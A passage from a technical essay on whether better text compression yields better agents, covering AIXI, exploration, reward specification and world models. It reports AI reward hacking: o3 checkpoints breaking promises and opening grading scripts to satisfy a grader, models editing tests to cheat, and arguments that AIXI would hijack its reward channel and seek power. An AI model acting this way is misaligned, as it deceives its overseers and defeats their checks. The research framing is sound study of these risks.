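Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and hope the proofs will help others find a natural one. Nobody has yet defined a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to assign each machine a probability according to how easily other machines can simulate it, but the equations for those probabilities have no solution.

Another idea is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The requirement would also allow some simple dogmas. For ε = 0.01, they calculate that the translator in one direction takes only 7 bits. The length of the other translator, apart from a fixed overhead, depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe π, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

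In one of Leike's examples, a machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary one, so the translator between them has length zero. At each step the machine also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would output an impossibly high value if it found one. This never happens if arithmetic is consistent. But the time-limited agent AIXItl follows only programs whose value it can prove, and its proofs use arithmetic, which can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore can't verify any program, so it has none to follow.

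In an ordinary programming language, a program that gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent goes right need not be longer than one that gives 0 forever, so B and C might get equal weights. The condition m(b − c) > a would then fail, and the agent would still stay left. An unbiased machine is not enough in this example, because the agent explores only if good surprises are more probable than ruinous ones.

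A real mixture contains many more programs, including some in which AIXI would lose little reward and learn a lot by trying right, so it might explore a good deal with such a language. The proofs show only that how much AIXI explores depends on the language. According to Leike, without further assumptions about the prior, we can't say that AIXI succeeds even at every slot-machine problem.

### Adding exploration

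*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists six variants of AIXI that researchers have proposed to repair these faults. They include the following.

- Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a whole horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again.
- Optimistic agents act on the most favourable environment that the evidence still allows.
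- BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore devised, estimates how much information it could gain by exploring. If the amount is above a threshold that falls over time, it seeks only information for a whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI.

All of them would try going right in the example. The optimistic agent does so at once, because B is the most favourable program. Thompson sampling does so when it draws B, which happens one time in ten. BayesExp would learn which of the three programs is true by going right and then back to left. That information is worth 1.36 bits, so BayesExp goes right once its threshold falls below 1.36 bits.

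Thompson sampling and BayesExp have guarantees that don't depend on the reference machine. BayesExp is weakly optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Leike and Hutter describe a version of it that an ordinary program can approach in the limit. Leike proves that Thompson sampling's expected shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, for any horizon.

Occasional random actions are a simpler remedy, but they don't always work. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent whose random actions become rarer over time can miss features of the environment that appear even more rarely.

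Extra exploration can also reduce total reward. Suppose an agent has 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent like AIXI stays with the first lever and gets 1 less reward than it would by always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling keeps trying other levers until it finds the best one, and Leike estimates that it gets about 50 less.

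### Mistakes that can't be undone

There is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose if the environment contains traps. The table shows the long-run reward per step for AIXI and Thompson sampling in the three-program example.

| True program | AIXI | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A (weight 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (weight 0.1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| C (weight 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

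If C is true, Thompson sampling still draws B one time in ten. The chance that it hasn't chosen to go right within 50 draws is about half a percent, and once it does, it earns nothing from then on. Thompson sampling then counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could earn more from that point. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it gives up 0.5 per step if B is true. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can satisfy their definition by walking into a "hell" it can't leave, which they see as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

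Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying everything, since any neglected course of action might have become the best one. So any event the agent could cause either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They regard the second outcome as a huge loss of ability for something like an autopilot.

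Leike shows that this conclusion doesn't hold for Thompson sampling if the agent can recover from every mistake and its horizon grows at a suitable rate. The average loss per step then goes to zero. No method of exploring can guarantee this if the agent faces two identical doors, with a reward of 1 forever behind one and 0 forever behind the other. Hutter says on the podcast that the real world is like the second case, because one second of inattention while driving can ruin the rest of a life, and that researchers have developed very little theory for it.

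Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information by doing so, and the probability of handing over falls to zero in the long run. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In an experiment in a simple environment with traps, it outperformed existing asymptotically optimal agents and its own weak mentor.

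The guarantee depends on what the mentor knows. If B is true and the mentor knows it, the mentor goes right and Mentee sees that going right is rewarded. If the mentor always stays left, Mentee is guaranteed only a reward of 0.5 per step.

### What a fixed text can settle

A program that compresses Wikipedia, like Solomonoff's predictor, doesn't choose actions, so it can't be wrong about the results of actions it hasn't tried. An agent that used the same model to choose its actions could make this mistake.

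Text could still help such an agent. Wikipedia records many things people have tried and how they turned out, including disasters that no agent should have to discover for itself. To that extent, text can serve as a mentor. The self-optimizing theorem, as Leike reads it, offers some support, since a Bayesian agent can learn to act well from the history of someone else who explored enough. But that history has to cover the choices the agent will face. If nobody has recorded what happens on the right, the weights of A, B and C do not change, and a smaller file does not show that they are correct.

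Even when the text contains the answer, the prize hardly rewards finding it, because the answer can save less than one bit while doubling the agent's reward, as it did in the original example.

No text can rule out a program that makes an exception for this particular agent. Under one such program, everything in enwik9 happens just as it did, but all rewards stop the first time the agent departs from π. This program gives the text exactly the same probability as the program without the exception, because the agent took no actions in the text. Only the extra code needed to state the exception counts against it, and the length of that code depends on the reference machine.

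## The view that the goal is the missing part

Suppose an agent can correctly predict the results of every action, including those it has never tried, and has unlimited time to plan. It still can't choose an action until something determines which results are better. In AIXI, this is determined by the reward, a number the agent receives from outside with every percept. If the reward is high for the wrong results, better prediction and planning only make the agent better at achieving them.

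### A number from outside

Two drivers who predict the same travel times can choose different roads because their rewards differ. Suppose both know that the motorway takes 30 minutes and the back road 20. A commuter whose reward is minus the number of minutes takes the back road, while a taxi driver who earns a euro a minute takes the motorway.

Better prediction helps the agent foresee its rewards, since they are part of its percepts. But a program that predicts the commuter's rewards can predict the taxi driver's if we add a minus sign. The minus sign changes which road the agent takes every day, even though it adds only a few bits to the total code length, however long the history is.

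Hutter's formal definition of intelligence combines compression with utility maximization, so Hutter doesn't claim that compression supplies the goal. On the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page, Hutter describes other sides of intelligence, such as creativity, learning and survival, as emerging from compression and utility maximization.

### Choosing a reward

For chess, the reward is easy to choose. In the 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter gives the agent 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Choosing a reward for an elevator controller is harder, as Hutter shows with an example from Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning. If the designer penalises the controller for the time people spend waiting, the controller picks everyone up and never lets anyone out, because time inside the elevator isn't penalised. If the designer then penalises the total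 time spent waiting and riding, the controller never fetches people from the top floor, because on average the trip isn't worthwhile.

Hutter gives no figures, but suppose the elevator has six passengers, a detour to the top floor would delay each of them by 20 seconds, and the controller plans 100 seconds ahead. The detour adds 120 seconds of waiting in total, while leaving one person upstairs adds at most 100. As long as the elevator stays this busy, the controller will keep leaving that person there. The controller can predict everything correctly under both rewards, so a more accurate model of the passengers wouldn't fix either problem.

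For a general-purpose agent, such as a household robot, Hutter proposes that people give rewards while it operates. The robot might come from the factory with an internal reward for keeping its battery charged. Its owner would then reward it for washing the dishes well and punish it for washing them badly. Hutter expects this to work reasonably well while the agent stays below human level, but compares it to raising children, who respond less well to rewards as they get older. So if the prize leads to more intelligent agents, it will also make this way of setting goals less reliable.

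### Information as the goal

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that needs no teacher. It keeps AIXI's predictor and planner but replaces the reward with information gained, so exploration becomes its goal instead of a means to reward. In the 2014 journal version, Orseau argued that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because someone has to define its tasks, and that it is arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

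The original version prefers histories to which its mixture gave a low probability, because an improbable history rules out many programs. In the first choice between left and right, program A had a weight of 0.8 and program B a weight of 0.2. Going left rules out neither, so the remaining weight is 1. Going right leaves 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true, an average of

0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68.

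The agent therefore goes right even with one step remaining, whereas AIXI would go left. Once the agent knows that B is true, it has no reason to prefer right to left, although right gives twice the reward.

This version works only in deterministic environments. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that the agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. If each frame had 1,000 random black or white dots, each frame would make the history 2^1000 times less probable, and few other observations would lower the probability as much. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrects this by measuring how much an observation changes the weights of the programs. Once the agent is sure that a coin is fair, another toss changes no weights and has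 no value to it. The corrected agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do.

Hutter says on the podcast that such an agent would be, in a sense, the optimal scientist. It would also have reasons to preserve itself, build helpers and perhaps explore space, since these would help it keep learning. But it would have no reason to wash the dishes unless doing so taught it something. The agent would therefore have a goal without needing a teacher to supply one, but that goal would not ensure that it did what people want.

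### Taking over the reward channel

A reward that comes from outside has to reach the agent through some channel, and a capable agent may find a way to control that channel. According to the LessWrong entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would do this rather than what its users were trying to train it to do.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, make the argument more precise with a hypothetical device called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent, and the agent can program it to replace any percept with another. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. The highest possible reward is 1. Programming the box to output 1 is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most

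P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1,

which generously assumes that without a box in the world the agent would get the highest reward anyway. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.5 without the box switches once it is 67 percent sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches at 91 percent. Better prediction can make an agent switch sooner, because a better predictor needs less evidence to recognise a box that is really there.

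Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not prove it. They assume the agent has explored enough to become confident about the box. AIXI might never explore that much if it gives enough weight to programs in which tampering ends all rewards.

They apply similar reasoning to agents with other goals.

| What the agent maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| The reward in each percept | Sets the reward to 1 |
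| Success at a task, judged by its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Information | Doesn't use the box consistently, because output it programmed itself teaches it little |

The prediction-seeking agent has much the same objective as an entrant for the Hutter Prize. A compressor can't change enwik9, so it can improve its score only by predicting the text better, whereas an agent that acts can make its observations easier to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent can use the same predictor, but it treats the box in the opposite way.

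Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose programs the environment can rewrite. An agent that sets its own reward to 1 loses reward only if something changes its program. Under some simplifying conditions, it therefore behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive.

Hutter has since accepted much of this criticism. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which Hutter co-wrote, nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually hijacks its reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

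### Putting the goal inside the agent

This is one of Wyeth and Hutter's reasons for replacing the reward with a utility function, a rule inside the agent that gives a value to each history. This value replaces the sum of rewards in the AIXI equation, and the rest of the equation stays the same. Mennen had proposed such a variant in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), because AIXI can optimise only the input it receives and not parts of the world it can't observe.

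Moving the goal inside the agent doesn't by itself prevent tampering. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a built-in goal, but it still uses the box because the goal refers only to observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h, by maximising P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length. This is the same as minimising

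|q| + log₂(1/P(h | q)),

which is also the combined length that the prize scores. The agent then considers the hidden states z that the program could have gone through and averages their utility:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u(h, z).

Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 if the dishes are clean and 0 if they aren't, and it tapes a photograph of clean dishes over its camera. It now observes clean dishes, but its history also includes taping up the photograph, so its model might give only a 5 percent probability to the dishes being clean. The robot's expected utility is then 0.05, and it would do better to wash them.

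Hibbard demonstrates this approach with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works in general. The designer must also describe "dishes" and "clean" before the agent has learned its model, and the agent fails if nothing in the learned model matches those descriptions.

Better prediction helps such an agent pursue its goal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and gets shot trying to dry their hair. But a short code length doesn't identify which part of the model stands for "clean". Two programs of the same length can assign the same probability to a history but represent the world differently.

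Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is best.

They also reconsider the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing percepts. Such a program may mean that the agent dies, or only that the future is unknown, in which case a cautious agent assumes the worst. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t).

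Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If the end means ignorance, the worst that can follow is this environment's lowest reward, 1 per step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3. The agent's choice changes although its predictor and the listed rewards stay the same.

Wyeth and Hutter want to let users specify the utility function, but they don't propose a particular one. Someone still has to state the goal correctly, and the elevator's designer could make the same two mistakes when writing a utility function.

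### What reinforcement learning teaches a model to follow

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but whether a trained model does is an empirical question, because a network can learn behaviour that earns reward without representing reward at all. Developers usually first train a language model to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend.

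In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI separate these two possibilities by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of a model on about 9,200 invented documents each, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards Python list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents don't describe how models behave.

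Both copies then write code. The measure is the share of list comprehensions in the first copy's code minus their share in the second's. A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. If the documents covered only the grader, the model might infer that users wanted the same thing. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that the researchers don't state the preferences in the prompt because models can be suspicious of claims they find there.

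Researchers tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

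They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

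The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The measure also rose in two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

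The trend in o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results. The results don't show a takeover like the one Ring and Orseau describe, because a model that satisfies its grader hasn't replaced the grader. But in the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of runs.

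The most useful comparison for Hutter's argument is between the two copies of the late checkpoint. They started as the same network, and both had information from the documents about what the grader and the leadership wanted, yet one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. Even when a model has this information, its behaviour still depends on which party it has learned to follow.

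### Capable agents with bad goals

One can reply that specifying a goal is a separate problem from intelligence, since an agent can pursue a bad goal very capably. The Legg-Hutter score reflects this view, because it averages over all computable environments, whatever they reward. If two chess programs both get 1 for losing, each needs skill to force the other to win. Likewise, the elevator controller that ignores the top floor may solve the problem its designer posed very well. Ring and Orseau make the same point about an agent that reprograms its reward, saying that from its own perspective the agent is just doing its job.

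This reply seems right about capability, and it weakens Orseau's objection. An agent needn't be less intelligent because its goal came from elsewhere. Hutter says on the podcast that people also have a biological reward function, which is to survive and spread. But the reply has the awkward consequence that if an environment lets an agent seize its reward channel, the Legg-Hutter score counts doing so as a success.

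Accepting this reply also means conceding that the prize measures at most one of the two concepts in Hutter's definition. If goals are a separate problem, better compression doesn't solve it, and we can't tell from a smaller compressed copy of enwik9 whether an agent built on the same model would do what anyone wants.

Text contains a lot of evidence about what people want. A program that predicts it well may learn that people on the top floor expect the elevator to come, and a designer could use that to write a better utility function. But an agent won't necessarily act on what it has learned. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late o3 checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, and it broke its promise to pass them.

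## Whether more accurate models give better control

For Hutter's argument to work, what is true of ideal predictions must also hold for small improvements in prediction. If it does, a somewhat more accurate model should usually earn an agent somewhat more reward.

### From wasted bits to lost reward

Two inequalities connect code length with reward. Suppose that after some history and action, the next percept e has a true probability p(e), and the model predicts q(e). Compared with someone who knows p, the model wastes an average of

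D = Σ_e p(e) · ln(p(e)/q(e))

per step. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Pinsker's inequality turns this waste into a limit on the error in the probabilities:

ε ≤ √(D/2).

Here ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. If ε is 0.01 and an event has a true probability of 30 percent, the model predicts between 29 and 31 percent.

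The simulation lemma, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, then limits the error in the value of a policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, and the limit ε holds in every situation, then

|V_q − V_p| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²,

where V_p is the policy's true value and V_q the value that the model implies. Both are plain sums of discounted rewards, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). To see where the formula comes from, consider one step. The model puts at most ε of the probability in the wrong place. This can change the value from then on by at most 1/(1 − γ), the difference between full reward forever and none. The same error can recur at every later step, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying the three factors gives the bound.

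Suppose the model wastes only 0.0002 nats per step, so that ε is at most 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing, because no policy can be worth more than 100. An agent that picks the policy that looks best under the model can lose up to twice the bound, because it may overrate one policy and underrate another. Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, reducing the bound from 99 to 1 would require about ten thousand times less waste. The latest prize-winning entry saved about 0.015 bits per character, which is about fifty times the waste in this example.

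The real loss is usually much smaller than the bound. Suppose a policy yields a reward of 1 per step until the agent has an accident, and nothing afterwards. The true risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000 per step, but the model's estimate is 1 in 2,000, which again wastes about 0.0002 nats. Under the model, the policy is worth 95.3, but its true value is 91.0. If a safe alternative yields 0.93 per step, worth 93 in all, the agent wrongly rejects it and loses 2. The agent would lose nothing if the model wasted the same 0.0002 nats on predicting the colours of passing cars.

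The lemma also requires the model to be accurate for the actions the planner will choose, which may not be the actions in the data. AIXI's guarantee has the same gap, since it covers only on-policy prediction. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the lemma with a second term, which grows as the agent's policy departs from the one that collected the data. Suppose the old policy took an action half the time and the planner always takes it. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, values lie between −100 and 100, but the second term alone is over 23,000. The lemma therefore guarantees nothing when the planner acts substantially differently from the old policy, even though a planner is meant to find better actions.

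### Likelihood and reward in experiments

The theory allows almost any outcome, so the question has to be tested in practice. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 neural-network models of cartpole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and 2,400 of half cheetah, in which it makes a two-legged figure run. They compared the reward a planner earned with each model to the model's log-likelihood, which is code length with the sign reversed. If a shorter code length reliably meant more reward, the correlations would be close to 1.

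| Data on which they measured likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The learning agent's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points spread over all possible situations | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In cartpole, a model's likelihood predicted reward best when Lambert and colleagues measured it on the states a good controller visits, and didn't predict reward when they measured it across the whole state space. Half cheetah doesn't follow this pattern. They link its result on expert data to unrecoverable failures in the early trials.

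They also showed that a model can become much less useful for control without its likelihood falling. They started with a cartpole model that gave a reward of 176, out of a maximum of about 180. They then searched for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned movements before and after the change looked much the same except for a single peak. Because they searched for bad models deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

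Lambert and colleagues found a milder mismatch between likelihood and reward in ordinary training. As the agent gathered more cartpole data, the reward reached its maximum well before the likelihood stopped improving, so the later gains in prediction did not increase the reward on this task.

### How a good predictor misleads a planner

One cause is that errors compound. A one-step test gives the model the true state each time, while a planner feeds the model's own predictions back into it. If every step adds an error of size ε, the predicted state can be off by tε after t steps. Over a horizon of H steps, the reward errors then add up like 1 + 2 + … + H, or roughly H²/2. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound of this form for models in which old errors neither grow nor shrink. Doubling the horizon can therefore quadruple the error in the predicted return,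 even if the one-step error stays the same.

Another cause is that code length weights each detail by how many bits a model saves by predicting it. Suppose a car's camera sees an advertising sign that alternates between two pictures. A model that learns the alternation saves one bit per frame. Another model learns that a warning light precedes a road closure, which saves 5 bits once every thousand frames, or 0.005 bits per frame. The first model compresses the video far better, but the second is more useful to the driver. The problem comes from details that a model can predict but the agent doesn't need. Pure noise doesn't cause it, because noise adds the same number of bits to every good model's code length.

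Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested whether more accurate models give better control in a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, six that matter to the task, such as the position of the key, and six that describe distractions, such as a light that switches on and off. They added noise to one group or the other. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the agent reached the goal 97 percent of the time with the first and 37 percent with the second. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the six numbers that matter.

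This result is partly due to the design, which let the planner read only the six relevant numbers. In practice nobody lists what is relevant, and when Wang and colleagues tried to estimate it from a learned model, the estimates didn't work well. They also found that learned models with similar average errors could be systematically wrong about rare events that decide the outcome. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes the same weakness in game rules that a language model writes as a program. The program can pass a check on sampled moves and still lose the game because it lacks a rule that rarely applies.

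Planners make such errors worse because they search for the plan with the highest estimate, which favors overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are each worth 0.5 and one that is worth 0.7. The model's estimates are correct on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate among the 1,000 inferior plans will typically be about 0.82, so the planner chooses the better plan only about one time in eight. Otherwise it chooses a plan worth 0.5 while typically expecting more than 0.8. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few situations in which an accurate model is wrong.

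Their remedy trains the model and the policy on a single objective, with a penalty for imagined steps that a classifier can tell from real ones. In an environment with chance events, the model that does best on this objective differs from the true one. It multiplies the true probability of each sequence of events by the reward that follows, then rescales. If two sequences are equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. As a compressor, it would use about 0.2 bits more per sequence than the true model, but Eysenbach and colleagues found in simple tasks that this optimism can help the agent explore. The penalty keeps the agent from overestimating its reward.

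### Predicting only what the decision needs

DeepMind's MuZero goes further and doesn't predict observations at all. Its network turns the board position into a list of hidden numbers and updates the list for each move it simulates. From the list it predicts only the reward, the value of the position and the move that a search would choose. Training corrects only these three predictions, so the hidden numbers needn't contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although its search had no access to the rules.

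The theory behind such models is called value equivalence. Suppose a model P̂ predicts rewards correctly but may be wrong about the next state s′. It is value equivalent to the true environment P, for some set of functions v that assign a value to each state, if

Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

for every state s, every action a and every v in the set. Planning uses the next state only through sums like these. If the set contains every v that the planner needs, the planner will therefore make the same decisions with either model.

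Such a model can be a very poor compressor. Suppose the next car to pass a driver is equally likely to be red or blue, and the colour makes no difference to the trip. A model that assigns blue a probability of one is value equivalent, but its code length is infinite if the car is red, because it gave red a probability of zero. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about robots: a compact model can improve their success without producing any image that a person could interpret. An agent therefore does not need to predict everything to act well on a given task.

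### World models in 2025 and 2026

"World model" is now the usual name for a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. Many work directly from images, and several recent studies measure both how accurately these models predict and how successful agents are when planning with them.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied LeWorldModel, which predicts a compact internal description of the next image instead of its pixels. They trained released versions for five more passes through the data, in three separate runs. On a block-pushing task, the first pass reduced the error in one-step predictions by 32 percent and raised the success rate from 90.0 to 94.4 percent. Over the next four passes, the error fell by another 11 percent, but the success rate stayed almost the same. Across the 15 models saved from the first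 pass onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

This might be because the success rate was already close to 100 percent, so Cheung and He looked separately at starting positions with little training data. Success from those positions began at 80 percent, rose to 89 after the first pass, and ended at 87.5, so the agent did not improve further even though it had room to. But each success rate came from only 50 test cases, so they could not have detected a gain of less than about 4 to 7 points. In another environment, a small two-room maze called TwoRoom, the error fell by 93 percent with no measurable change in success.

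*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel in TwoRoom. More accurate models succeeded more often when the goal was 25 steps away, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin when the goal was 100 steps away.

A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), traced the failure to how the planner scored predicted futures. The planner gave better scores to futures in which the model's internal description of the final state was closer to that of the goal. Beyond a certain point, the distance between the descriptions shrank as the agent moved further from the goal, so the planner could lead the agent away from it. Singh replaced this measure without retraining the world models. One new measure was the distance between positions calculated from the internal descriptions. The other was an estimate of the number of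 steps between the two states, which takes account of the wall between the rooms. The table shows how often the agent reached a goal 100 steps away. An error of 1 would be no better than predicting that nothing moves.

| One-step error | Original measure | Distance between positions | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.116 | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.410 | 14% | 70% | 34% |
| 0.829 | 80% | not reported | not reported |

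This supports Hutter's side. The most accurate model had contained the necessary information all along, and even 75 steps ahead its error was only 19 percent of the error from predicting no movement. With both new measures, the more accurate of the two models also did better. But two models in one maze are very little evidence, and the comparison with the third is uneven because Singh reports no result for it with a new measure. The original result also still shows the risk of choosing a model by prediction error alone, which would have picked the version that reached 26 percent instead of the one that reached 80 percent.

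Studies of models that generate video find a similar gap, but their scores are further from code length, since a video can look sharp without being a probable continuation. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. It had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.360 with success when the models planned a robot's actions, though they tested just six models as planners. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), one model scored higher than another at predicting touch, 0.456 against 0.278, but never managed to insert a plug, while the other succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. The model with the best touch scores succeeded every time. *Motubrain* (2026) also reports a model that led both the video ranking and the comparison of robot success, with a success rate of 95.8 percent over 50 tasks.

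The link is stronger when accuracy means correctly predicting the effects of actions. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had an agent move through simulated buildings to identify partly hidden objects. Success rose with how closely the predicted views matched what the agent's movements really produced, but attractive video didn't ensure success. Training one video generator on recorded movements and their results raised success from 58.3 to 62.6 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for an agent without a world model. Success also rose from 53.4 to 61.0 percent when another model simulated about 11 futures per episode instead of 3. With robot arms, where the model has to predict contact and force, the best improvement over an agent without a world model was only 2 percentage points.

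*ProWorld* (2026) reports the closest agreement, but for an easier use of a model. It runs existing robot policies inside a world model and compares their success there with their success in reality. Over 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation was 0.95, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. The simulation lemma limits the error in this kind of prediction, the value of a given policy. A planner that searches thousands of new action sequences needs a more accurate model, because it will find whichever sequence the model overrates most. Even for given policies, the predictions were too optimistic about weak ones. Adding examples of failure to the training data lowered the predicted success rate from about 34 to 27 percent for a policy whose real rate is 20 percent.

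### One model for many goals

Hutter can accept these findings, because the mismatch between prediction and control disappears when the model is perfect. If the model's probabilities are correct for every action, ε is zero, so its value estimates are correct for every policy and the planner has no errors to exploit. A perfect model also predicts both the advertising sign and the warning light. The mismatch comes from limits on data, network capacity and time.

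Some of it also comes from trusting one fitted model, or a handful of them. Wei and colleagues note that learning from one-step predictions is optimal in theory for an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the model and accounts for that uncertainty when planning. AIXI does both, so it would discount a plan that looks good under only a few improbable programs. Wei and colleagues add that tracking this uncertainty is generally intractable.

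Hutter's better reply is that an agent may have to pursue more than one goal. MuZero's hidden numbers serve the reward it trained on, and an agent that later had to count red cars could not use a model that always predicts blue. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of models with the same total error reversed when the task changed. In one version of the task, the colour that had been a distraction showed which of two goals was safe.

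The definition of value equivalence leads to the same conclusion. If there are 1,000 possible next states, each function v gives one equation for their probabilities, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 gives another. With 999 sufficiently different functions, only the true probabilities satisfy all the equations. An agent that must be ready for any goal, as Hutter's definition of intelligence requires, therefore has to predict everything.

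But this breadth can slow a limited agent's learning, as Lambert and colleagues found when they added irrelevant data to the cartpole model's training. They also found, however, that a model trained with the cart near the centre did worse when the goal lay further out, where it had seen little data. An agent that will face many tasks needs wide coverage, but that doesn't mean it should weight details by the bits they save. The warning light could matter to every driver, whatever the destination, and it would still save only 0.005 bits per frame.

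## Whether better text compression makes better agents

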